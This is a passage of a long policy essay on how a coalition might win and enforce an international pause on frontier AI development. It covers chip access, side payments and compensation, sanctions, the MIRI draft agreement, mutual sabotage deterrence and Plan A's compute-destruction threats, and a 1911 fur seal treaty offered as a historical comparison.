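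**Chips** are the riskiest thing to give, but many governments want them. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks 185 national AI projects, 59% of which build infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers. Some of these governments want to depend less on the United States or China. A coalition would prefer to rent them time on chips in another country, because it could end the rental as soon as inspectors found a breach, but renting would give them less independence than owning the chips.

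A chip that can run a model can usually help train one. Scher and colleagues therefore propose keeping inspectors with the chips at first and later relying on tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips. If those mechanisms worked, a coalition could provide more chips with fewer inspections.

The United States has already tried attaching conditions to chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped chip exports to most countries, but let approved data-centre operators buy more if they met American standards, including having a plan to limit Chinese equipment. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one purpose was to lock countries into American infrastructure before China could supply an alternative. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May and has since been "auctioning access to the highest bidder", according to Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction*.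 A state that can buy chips outright has little reason to accept a pause to get them, and states that saw the rule withdrawn within four months may doubt that the next offer will last.

**Access to models** is less risky to provide, since the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can cut off a customer immediately. But Dennis and colleagues point out that people nearly everywhere can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and that benefit sharing is redundant if the market would spread the benefits anyway. A coalition would therefore have to offer its members better models or lower prices than non-members can get. Better models can also write the code for AI research, so in the Plan A scenario, members release models that are deliberately made bad at writing that code.

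**Shared revenue** could be a cash transfer, a global development fund or shares in AI companies. Cash paid in regular instalments is easy to stop. Shares are less suited to supporting a pause, because a government that owned part of a frontier developer would profit when the pause ended and might press to end it early. The amount available also differs enormously between plans. Under the MIRI ceiling, the money would have to come from models of roughly today's ability. In the Plan A scenario, the economy nearly doubles each year by the early 2030s. If that happened, even a small percentage would be a very large sum.

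**A joint laboratory** appears in several of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review. In Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, a shared laboratory does safety research and is also the only place allowed to train models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, up to a limit of 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reserve all training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a similar consortium. A country with good researchers and few chips could then take part in frontier development that it could not carry out alone. However, such a laboratory is a frontier developer, and its staff would take home what they learned if their government left. A laboratory limited to alignment research avoids most of these problems but is a weaker inducement, particularly because every state benefits from published safety findings, member or not. Scher and colleagues would allow a shared development project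 only as one of the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions.

**Market access** may suit China best, because it could be valuable without involving AI. China leads the United States in making electric cars, batteries and solar panels, and the United States put a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024. Lower tariffs would help Chinese manufacturers, and Washington could raise the tariffs again if China broke out of the pause. American carmakers and their workers would bear much of the cost, so they would lobby against a pause that had not previously affected them.

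**Help with verification** costs very little by comparison. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the first round of monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that later hardware would cost 0.1% to 1% as much as each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. Few states would join just to get free inspection equipment, but offering it removes one reason to refuse and could make an agreement possible among states that already want one. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling has left even the Chinese government unsure where some of its chips are. If so, China couldn't prove that it was complying, and money and equipment for finding those chips would help both sides.

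**Security guarantees** matter to a government that wants advanced AI mainly for defence. A guarantor could promise to come to its aid if a neighbour attacked, or to share defensive technology if the neighbour broke the pause. Such a promise is hard to believe because it requires little of the guarantor until it has to be kept. Nuclear guarantees have had the same problem for decades.

### Data centres in Mongolia and Canada

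Because Plan A lets compute keep growing, the AI Futures Project wants a way to undo that growth if the agreement fails. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's new data centres. One method is a kill switch, under which chips in each country would stop working unless the rival government regularly sent a code.

The other method is for each power to build its new data centres near the other. The United States might build in Mongolia, and China might build in Canada. If relations broke down, each power could seize the other's nearby sites, and the owners would presumably destroy their chips first. Kokotajlo wants this to happen without missiles landing near any capital.

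The host is paid for its land and the risk. Kokotajlo suggests money, jobs, a right to see what the data centres are doing and perhaps part ownership. When his interviewer doubted that Canadians would agree, he answered that another country could take Canada's place and that many countries would welcome the influence. Some probably would, but the host would be agreeing in advance that a foreign power may take over buildings on its territory in a crisis. The host would also control the electricity supply and could ask for better terms each time another data centre opened.

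*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects more broadly that Plan A lets each power cripple the other's economy but has no procedure for settling disputes before that point. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes a worrying discovery, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree to ban it. A country whose economy depended less on AI might even gain by triggering the economic destruction for reasons unrelated to safety. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even without one. The lack of a dispute procedure gives a smaller member a reason to discount the whole offer, because the value of its data centres would depend on the restraint of two other governments.

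Letting members catch up also creates more places where a breakout could start. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that during the 2030s more and more companies and countries would have enough hardware and know-how for a dangerously fast burst of AI development. A defector could apply all the forbidden software techniques almost at once, and might have superintelligence within a week. Destroying the new data centres would remove the hardware that members had received, but the research would remain widely known.

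### Promises that a winner could break

A country might give up its AI programme now in return for a share of the wealth that AI will create in the late 2030s. By then, the frontier countries may be so much stronger that it could do nothing if they didn't pay. Regular instalments protect the country only while its threat to resume development still gives it leverage. A complete freeze would preserve most of that leverage. If the leading countries kept growing stronger, the leverage would shrink every year, and the threat would be worthless against a state that controlled a superintelligence.

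Small differences in growth would compound quickly. In Alexander's example, one economy grows at 150% a year and another at 100%. If they start at the same size, the first is about nine times larger after ten years.

Plan A aims to avoid having a single winner. Several countries would reach the frontier at about the same time, and members would cap their economic growth at one doubling a year through tradable limits on compute. A commenter on the critique of Plan A argues that any group strong enough to carry out such a plan would do better to carry it out without sharing power. Kokotajlo thinks abuse would at least be harder if many countries had frontier AI and the public could see how developers train it.

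Scher and colleagues largely avoid the problem of how to divide the gains because they promise less. Members can use today's AI straight away, but no one is supposed to gain anything more until the restrictions end. The problem would return then, and they suggest that world leaders might make limits on the concentration of power a condition for resuming development.

A recipient worried about broken promises could ask for benefits up front, such as chips on its own territory or shares in its own name. But a coalition can't easily withdraw these if the recipient cheats. A trustee acceptable to both sides could hold the shares and release them a few at a time, although a superpower that had broken its other promises might not respect the trustee either.

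### States that build AI to be paid for stopping

If the coalition pays the most to the states most able to build frontier AI, other states have a reason to develop that ability or to appear to have it. A government might announce a national AI project it doesn't intend to finish, then wait for an offer.

Such a threat would be credible from European countries acting together in a way that it would not be from one small country. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), European and other middle powers could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling their compute, though keeping up afterwards would take far more investment. The paper also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, although many of them may now live in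 California and would have to want to move. Even so, a credible joint threat is a problem for Alexander's assumption that other countries can't do much.

Scher and colleagues would deal with bluffing mostly by keeping chips away from states outside the agreement, so that a bluff never became a real programme. A coalition could also base its payments on population or income, regardless of AI capability, or set a cut-off date and pay nothing extra for projects begun after it. These rules remove the reward for bluffing, but the coalition would overpay many states that would have joined for less, and might offer too little to the few that are both capable and reluctant. If a state ignored the cut-off and built a real frontier programme, the coalition would have to break its own rule or put pressure on that state.

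Poorer governments have the opposite worry. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefit sharing to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. A country that ran its hospitals and tax offices on a foreign AI model would find it hard to refuse the supplier's demands.

### What the chip-making states could demand

Alexander expects little trouble from the chip supply chain. He writes that the relevant companies are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes", and that the two powers would tell them to sell only to licensed customers.

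Recent experience suggests it would be slower than that. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American export controls drew Japan and the Netherlands unwillingly into the competition with China. Both adopted their own controls in 2023 but still resist some of what the United States wants. Japan and South Korea were founding signatories of Pax Silica, the American-led alliance to secure the supply of AI technology, but Taiwan and the Netherlands took part only as guests, according to CEPA's *Pax Silica*. Thirty-five countries then signed a declaration on AI opportunity in June 2026, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). A declaration on opportunity is easy to sign, whereas a pause might require the same governments to let their best companies sell less.

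Advanced AI chips depend on all four suppliers, including Japan, which provides chemicals and optics. How much the four could charge for cooperating depends on the kind of pause. To stop new chips from reaching a state, the coalition may need only one of them to refuse to supply, so it could make them compete on price. Plan A needs all four to keep producing. If each could halt production and asked for 40% of what the coalition gained from the agreement, their demands would total 160% and there would be no deal. The coalition would do better to negotiate with all four together and agree on a single sum for them to divide.

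Inspectors counting chips at the factory would need Taiwan's cooperation more than anyone's, whichever plan they were enforcing.

A supplier that loses sales under the MIRI ceiling might accept guaranteed purchases of other kinds of chip, or money to convert its factories. A seat on the governing council would cost less, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so it can act quickly, and admitting all four suppliers would triple its size.

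Taiwan would probably want security more than money. Many Taiwanese think the world's dependence on their chip factories helps protect them from China, and a pause that cut demand for advanced chips would weaken that protection. The obvious compensation is an American guarantee of Taiwan's defence. But China claims the island and would lead the coalition with the United States, so Beijing would be very unlikely to sign an agreement that contained one. Taiwan's formal status would be easier to settle, because it joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory" and could join a pause under similar wording.

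The suppliers' power also has limits. All four depend on the United States for some mix of defence, components and customers. China is working hard to replace what it buys from them, so the suppliers will get the best terms if they bargain early.

### Compensating companies and investors

The sums at stake in the industry are very large. The Carnegie Endowment puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion, or 2% of US economic output. That is about 17 times the $40 billion price that AFP's *Nvidia-backed consortium makes $40 bn data center deal* (2025) reports for a company with more than 50 data centres in the Americas. Worldwide, companies and governments are spending almost $1 trillion on data centres.

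Most of this equipment would still be useful in a pause. Kokotajlo guesses that frontier companies use about half their computing budget for research and training and the rest to serve customers. If half of that $670 billion had no other use, the loss on one year's investment would be $335 billion. This estimate is high because much of the spending is unrelated to frontier training, and companies could use many of the training chips to serve customers at a lower price. The fall in share prices could exceed the loss on equipment, because investors in a company like Anthropic have mostly paid for profits it has yet to make.

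Governments have bought out restricted industries before, for much less:

| Restriction | Compensation |
|---|---|
| American alcohol prohibition, 1920 | None for brewers and distillers |
| End of American tobacco quotas, 2004 | About $10 billion over ten years, which tobacco manufacturers and importers paid |
| Germany's nuclear exit, settled in 2021 | About €2.4 billion to four energy companies |
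| Germany's exit from brown coal | Up to €4.35 billion to two companies |

American law would not require much compensation for idle chips. The Supreme Court held in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) that a state could ban brewing without paying a brewer whose building had lost most of its value, and courts still seldom order payment when a rule restricts property but leaves its owners other uses for it. Forcing developers to disclose trade secrets could cost the government more. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation for disclosing them if it had promised confidentiality. Plan A would make developers publish their most valuable methods, so it might lead to larger claims than the stricter MIRI agreement, which would leave chips underused but would not require developers to reveal their secrets.

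The German nuclear case shows how the timing of a restriction affects the compensation a government may owe. In 2010 the government extended the lives of the country's reactors, then reversed itself a few months later after the Fukushima accident. The Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but said the companies were due some compensation for investments they had made in reliance on the extension. A government that promised never to restrict AI would strengthen later claims of this kind. Clear warning of a possible pause would weaken them and might also discourage some of the investment.

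Compensation may be worth paying even where no court would order it, because companies that expect to be ruined will spend heavily to prevent a pause. Taxpayers would resent giving hundreds of billions of dollars to some of the richest companies in the world. As in the tobacco buyout, the money could instead come from a levy, in this case on companies that still sold AI services during the pause. It would go to those that lost the most, such as chip makers and developers that had just built a training centre. The companies with the most customers would pay the most, and a freeze would tend to protect those same companies from competition.

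## Pressure on states that refuse or cheat

Some states would refuse every payment a coalition could afford, and others would take the money and cheat. The coalition's options depend on how much time it has and how well the target can retaliate. A state still trying to acquire its first thousand chips may be years from a dangerous model, whereas a frontier developer that has secretly restarted may be months from one. Sanctions that would wear down a small economy might only start a trade war with China or the United States.

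### From accusation to force

| Pressure | What it could achieve | How soon | Cost to the sender | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | Embarrass the target and alert other states | Days | May reveal how the sender got its evidence | Denial and counter-accusation |
| Denial of chips and cloud access | Slow new development | Days for cloud access, a year or more for chips | Lost sales, and a push for rival suppliers | Smuggling, renting abroad, home-made chips, limits on mineral exports |
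| Trade and financial sanctions | Make refusal expensive for the whole economy | Months to years | Lost trade and higher prices | Counter-sanctions and new trading partners |
| Sabotage | Delay a project | Weeks or months | Retaliation in kind | Repairs, hidden sites, sabotage of the sender's own projects |
| Military force | Destroy buildings and hardware | Days | Possibly war | Retaliation, then a better-hidden programme |

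An accusation alone seldom changes what a government does, but it can lead to stronger pressure. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing American companies' secrets, and the next year it threatened sanctions. Presidents Xi and Obama agreed in September 2015 that neither government would hack for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found far fewer Chinese intrusions by 2016, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China was breaking the agreement.

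An accuser can also leave the other government a way out by not blaming it directly. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American frontier models by training on their outputs. It did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the campaigns, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Cutting off a state's cloud access works at once, and three American companies have around 60% of the world cloud market. Cutting off chip supplies works more slowly because the state keeps the chips it already has. Both measures slow the state's AI development even if it never complies, so it has good reason to believe the threat.

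General sanctions can hurt even a government with little AI industry to lose. They work better against a state that refuses to join than against one that cheats, because a secret frontier project might finish before the sanctions had much effect.

Sabotage and force delay a state's AI development but don't make the state comply with a pause. Like strikes on nuclear sites, they can destroy equipment but leave the knowledge of how to rebuild it. The two countries with the most advanced AI also have nuclear weapons, so a threat of force is least believable against the states most able to build superintelligence.

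### American chip controls on China

Of these pressures, denying chips has the longest record in AI, although the United States has not used it to obtain a pause. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to sell China the best AI chips and the equipment to make them. It has since both tightened and loosened its policy, as with the H20 and H200 chips, and Chinese companies have also been able to use restricted chips by renting them abroad.

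The controls have probably slowed China's AI development. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the heads of China's top laboratories had been complaining about a shortage of compute, and that some thought they might never catch up. But chips are only part of the explanation, because these laboratories are also short of money. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the same newspaper that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese developers about $20 billion.

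China has still stayed close behind the United States. Scher and colleagues put the American lead at around six months in late 2025, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* put it at perhaps eight months the following summer. Two rough estimates don't show a trend, but either lead would be far too short for a coalition relying on chip denial to keep a determined China from superintelligence.

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 advanced chips into China the year before despite export controls, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A Hoover Institution news list cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Chinese universities with military links had bought servers containing restricted AI chips. If a pause were agreed later, inspectors would have to find all these chips. Half-enforced controls give owners a reason to hide chips, which may be why 80,000 Hours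 includes "enforcing or repealing export controls" in the groundwork for Plan A.

China has also responded with its own controls. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need licences for many products containing its rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Within weeks the two governments had suspended most of these measures for a year, and China's pressure had led the United States to postpone a rule extending its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

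### How the controls affected the Geneva talks

In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI risk. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

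American officials had said beforehand that the controls were not up for negotiation, so China came to the talks with a grievance that no concession of its own could remove. The controls might have had a different effect if Washington had offered to relax some in return for limits on both sides, but nobody tried this.

Despite this distrust, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that November that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The suspicion that stalled the Geneva talks would matter much more for a pause, which, unlike that promise, would require both countries to give up a technology they were using to compete.

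In his account of Plan A for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that China is losing the race and so would gain from an enforced tie, which helps negotiators. If he is right, chip controls give China a reason to sign by keeping it behind. The argument requires China to believe that it is losing and that Washington is really offering a tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China thinks it is losing, because it leads in electricity, robots, batteries and much else and may not expect a few months' lag in AI to ruin it. Sullivan's remark casts doubt on whether China would believe the offer.

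### What the MIRI agreement permits

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member that suspects another state of a violation would first tell that state of its concern. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the member can ask the executive council to help settle the matter and can request a short-notice inspection, for which the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

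Protective actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The draft treats them as a last resort. Outside emergencies, members should first try trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But a secret project close to completion, the case members fear most, would be an emergency, so they might skip these milder steps.

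The council's powers would be weakest against its two founders, the United States and China. Inspections need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Each also has a veto in the Security Council. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries gather their own intelligence and giving them everything the agreement's technical staff collect.

A member may take protective action without the council's permission if it has "credible evidence" that any state, inside or outside the agreement, is building superintelligence or is about to. The council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under the UN Charter, although the article they cite refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one.

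The draft tries to keep such actions limited. A state that acts must announce which facilities it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the threat of AI as a pretext to take territory or overthrow a government. Members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions, but non-parties would have made no such promise. Even a member would probably judge an attack on its own data centres by the damage rather than by whether the attack met the treaty's conditions.

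MIRI's *Summary* says the agreement is meant to avert military conflict by giving frightened states other options. Some governments might consider sabotage or force with or without a treaty, and agreed procedures could give them time to check whether an alarm is false. But the draft also makes attacking another country's data centres look more acceptable, and a state looking for an excuse could abuse that.

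According to MIRI, a state that withdrew from the agreement would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and would still face protective actions if it then raced for superintelligence.

### Managing without every country

MIRI argues that a coalition can work without all of the world's nearly 200 states joining if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. States outside the coalition would get no new chips or chip-making equipment and could not rent the coalition's chips. Their existing chips would gradually wear out. The coalition would also ban imports of AI services developed outside it, so that its own companies would not lose customers to less careful rivals.

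The argument is strongest for states with few chips. MIRI says it is vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, and it expects to persuade them mainly through their dependence on trade and technology from the United States and China. If either the United States or China stayed out, the coalition would lose much of that influence. China is also trying to build its own complete chip supply chain, though MIRI describes its progress as slow.

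Better algorithms could weaken the coalition's control over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 120 in four years, which would be much easier to smuggle and hide. A poor state working alone would progress more slowly, and MIRI thinks it would take many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. But the coalition would still care a lot about researchers who moved abroad, because they could help such a state improve its algorithms faster.

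### Limits on capital and travel

Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reproduces five questions that Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, put to advocates of a pause. Ball asks whether, if only the United States and China stopped, Washington would need capital controls to keep American investors from funding chip factories, data centres and laboratories elsewhere. He also asks whether it would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers. He notes that both measures are common in autocracies, and asks whether a pause would therefore have to be global.

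Limits on investment could be narrow. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese AI companies, including some that develop models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. States in a pause could extend a similar rule to every non-party without restricting ordinary investment. It would stop large funds and public companies more reliably than rich individuals who already have money abroad.

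Governments can also restrict people's work without restricting their travel. The chip rules of October 2022 barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and some American engineers stopped work there within days. The MIRI draft similarly forbids members and their citizens from funding, teaching, supervising or equipping prohibited research anywhere. MIRI would warn researchers that they risk arrest if they move abroad to continue, and would discourage those with sensitive knowledge from visiting rogue states. It would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for other states to hire.

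These measures would not stop someone who never intended to come home, so a frightened government might want to revoke researchers' passports. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing secret agents. Revoking a researcher's passport only because of what they know would go much further.

These measures would be more intrusive the more people they covered. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. The most relevant hardware companies employ around a million people. A government could track a few hundred researchers through interviews and employment records, but confining a million hardware workers would justify Ball's comparison with autocracies.

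In the forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's writers objected that restricting what researchers may publish would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

Ball is right that wider membership would help. Researchers who moved between member countries would face the same rules in both, so neither country would need to keep them at home. A coalition can therefore start small, as MIRI proposes, but the smaller it is, the more it may have to restrict its own citizens.

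### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a way for rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried aggressively to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to attacking data centres.

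Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that sabotage is relatively easy and that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position. They want governments to make it more stable, for instance by agreeing in advance which responses would follow which provocations and by building large data centres away from cities.

According to Longterm Wiki, critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy object that rivals may not see a dangerous project in time, that nobody has defined the point at which sabotage would begin, and that sabotage could escalate into war. They also think the comparison with nuclear weapons is poor. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state relying on MAIM has to strike first, based on intelligence about what a model might soon be able to do. Even successful sabotage may only delay the project, so the state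 has to be ready to repeat it.

Supporters reply that MAIM describes a situation that already exists, whether or not anyone likes it, and that it could be a basis for cooperation and verification. The first point does not answer the objections. Even if rivals would sabotage such a project, the threat deters a government only if that government expects the sabotage, and it can't expect sabotage at a point that nobody has defined.

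The second part is more persuasive, because a state that fears being sabotaged by mistake has a reason to let rivals see what it is doing. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a defence of the proposal, argues that powerful states will want others to know where their high-end chips are, just as the United States has an interest in Russia knowing where its nuclear material is. It accepts that states cannot reliably deter terrorists and other private groups, and proposes keeping large amounts of compute from them instead.

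MAIM would not produce a coordinated pause on its own. It is supposed to deter a sudden bid for dominance, but states could keep advancing together, and a rival might tolerate each small step until the steps added up to something dangerous.

### Plan A's threat to destroy compute

Plan A makes a similar threat part of an agreement, through its kill switches and its data centres in Mongolia and Canada. Forethought explains why the threat has to be so drastic. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a burst of AI-driven AI research about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed, a burst that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

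The other side would have to detect the breach, be sure of it, and destroy the data centres within that time. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence of an AI breakout might be the judgement of a panel of experts who often disagree.

Forethought mainly worries that neither government would carry out its threat to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated. Suppose the United States cheats. If China destroys American data centres, the United States will destroy China's, and both economies will lose the machines they run on. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheating country could quickly rebuild. If China holds back, it keeps its economy and can try to catch up. Fear of retaliation is useful in a nuclear standoff because it keeps both sides from firing, but here it would keep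 China from punishing the United States for cheating.

Carrying out the threat would also leave China weaker. Plan A projects that in 2040 the United States will have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. Each will also keep some older chips in storage, out of the other's reach, with the United States holding 80% of these and China 8%. Destroying all other compute would therefore increase the American advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1.

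Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies before anyone could stop it. Forethought also proposes freezing compute and letting algorithms improve slowly, which would leave a cheat less hardware to use and give the other side more time to respond. It admits that progress through hardware is probably safer in itself, since developers can build large models whose reasoning people can read. It also admits that secret projects could copy better algorithms more easily than they could obtain more chips.

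### Whether shared fear is enough

Such threats are hard to make believable, which supports the view that they are mostly unnecessary. Katzke and Futerman argue that governments that understood the danger would want to stop for their own safety. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* likewise says that a shared instinct for self-preservation may allow cooperation even without formal regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think cooperation can work, but they allow for "carefully crafted deterrence measures". They warn that a race could itself lead one country to start a preventive war.

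Events in May 2026 give this view some support. According to the Los Angeles Times, shared alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model brought Washington and Beijing back to discussing an emergency channel, which neither export controls nor earlier talks had done. But the alarm was mainly about Mythos as a cyberweapon, and a government that fears a rival's weapon may want one of its own. Only the fear of losing control of AI turns the race into a trust dilemma, because it gives a government a reason not to build the technology at all.

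Strong enforcement also depends on fear. Forethought notes that Plan A's threat works only while both governments remain convinced that a breakout would be intolerable, and a new president may not share that conviction. While both governments are that afraid, they may need little more than verification. If one loses its fear, it may cheat, and the other must be frightened enough to accept an enormous loss in response. Denying chips is less drastic but more reliable, because it does much less harm to the state imposing it. It is also useful against smaller states, whose leaders may never share the superpowers' fears.

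### Pressure from middle powers

So far the United States and China have applied the pressure, but they are also the countries most likely to refuse a pause. Middle powers, such as the larger European countries, Japan and India, cannot win a race to superintelligence and would suffer from its failures as much as anyone, so they have reasons to press both countries to pause.

The gentlest approach is persuasion. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* urges middle powers to approach American AI companies directly and encourage cooperation through universities and non-governmental organisations. This requires few resources and provokes nobody, but a government that has decided to race gets no new reason to stop.

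A much tougher proposal is a treaty among middle powers that does not wait for either superpower. Members would cut off exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and refuse AI services from them. If an outsider's research crossed agreed limits, every member would impose the same penalties at once, escalating from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would claim a right to act in self-defence.

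The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. By recent figures, the European Union and India would together narrowly pass both thresholds. A coalition that size could do serious economic damage to either superpower, and the proposal rests on the hope that each superpower would eventually join to avoid isolation and to leave its rival as the last one outside.

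A superpower could not easily punish one member for a penalty that the whole group imposed, but it could still approach members one at a time. Washington might threaten to withdraw one European country's defence guarantee or offer another lower tariffs, and the first to leave would get the best terms. A supporter of the proposal responded by suggesting very heavy penalties for members that defect, but members would have to fear those penalties more than anything the United States could threaten. The claim to self-defence is even less believable, since few middle powers would attack a nuclear-armed state.

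Some middle powers have a stronger position because they supply chips or chip-making equipment. Forethought suggests that they could threaten to sell these to China instead of the United States, and could later demand kill switches on American data centres. It proposes this to secure their access to American AI, not to obtain a pause. Selling to China would give a second country the means to race, so middle powers that wanted a pause would do better to threaten to withhold supplies from both countries.

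Such an embargo would have to come early. Existing data centres would keep running, and the proposal for a middle-power treaty accepts that even complete isolation might fail once a superpower believed it was close to superintelligence and the total victory that would bring.

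## Ozone, fur seals and climate: payments and trade penalties in environmental treaties

For more than a century, governments have used payments and trade penalties to sustain environmental treaties. One of these treaties ended a global industry, but countries broke their promises under others without penalty. The earliest success was a fur seal treaty with only four parties.

### The fur seal convention of 1911

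Northern fur seals spend most of the year in the open ocean and come ashore in summer to breed on a few islands in the North Pacific. In 1911 the largest herd bred on the US-owned Pribilof Islands. Russia had a smaller herd and Japan a very small one. On land, hunters could pick out young males that the herd could spare, but at sea they shot mostly females. NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, a short history by the US oceans agency, explains that killing a female effectively killed three seals, because she was carrying an embryo and had a pup ashore that would starve.

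By the 1900s Canadian and Japanese crews were doing the hunting at sea. The United States had banned its own citizens from it in 1897, but an international tribunal had ruled in 1893 that it had no authority over foreign ships on the high seas. The limits the tribunal set bound only British and American ships. Japanese crews began hunting the American herd in 1901 and soon had 30 to 50 vessels a year in the Bering Sea, according to *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, a 1911 editorial in the *American Journal of International Law*. Britain, which conducted Canada's foreign policy, wanted compensation for Canada's sealers, and a deal with Britain was useless unless Japan signed too. Congress twice considered ending the dispute by killing the whole Pribilof herd. Like Plan A's threat to destroy compute, this would have harmed the country making the threat more than anyone else.

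The *International Convention—Fur Seals* (1911) banned hunting at sea and divided the harvest on land. The United States and Russia each promised 15% of their skins to Canada and 15% to Japan. Japan promised 10% of its small harvest to each of the other three. The United States also advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan, which it would recover by keeping some of their later skins. The United States had insisted on the right to suspend the harvest, so without the advance Britain and Japan might have given up hunting at sea and received nothing in return.

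Any member's navy could seize a ship caught hunting at sea, though only the ship's own country could try the crew. Members also had to close their ports to such ships and refuse skins without an official mark of lawful harvest. Ships from a fifth country could still hunt legally but would have struggled to sell their catch, because the London fur market was in a member's territory. In *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, Barrett lists deterring newcomers as one of five elements of the treaty's success.

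The Pribilof herd grew from a low of an estimated 216,000 seals in 1912, according to NOAA, to 2.2 million in the 1950s, according to NMFS, the US fisheries service. A five-year American ban on commercial killing on land helped, but it would have achieved little if hunting at sea had continued. In the 1890s, ships' crews killed more than 42,000 seals a year in the Bering Sea. In 1941 the harvest on the Pribilofs was 95,016. After giving away 30% of a harvest that size, the United States would still have had about 66,500 skins. The ban on hunting at sea produced the gain that made the side payments possible, and the payments grew with the herd.

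The price was low partly because hunting at sea was already failing. The United States refused to pay Canada for giving up a business that, in the editorial's words, "already was no longer profitable". The editorial may understate Canada's losses, since one of the American negotiators sat on the journal's board, but few seals were left to hunt by then.

Despite the payments, Japan gave notice in 1940, complaining that the seals ate too many fish, and the convention ended the next year. At the 1941 harvest Japan's share would have been about 14,000 skins, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 1,000. Worsening relations with the United States probably mattered more than fish or fur. The United States, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1957. Under a clause in that treaty, described in *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study by the UN's food agency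 (FAO), any member with an unresolved complaint about a violation could end the whole agreement in nine months. The 1911 convention did not let any member leave for 15 years.

### Why DuPont changed sides

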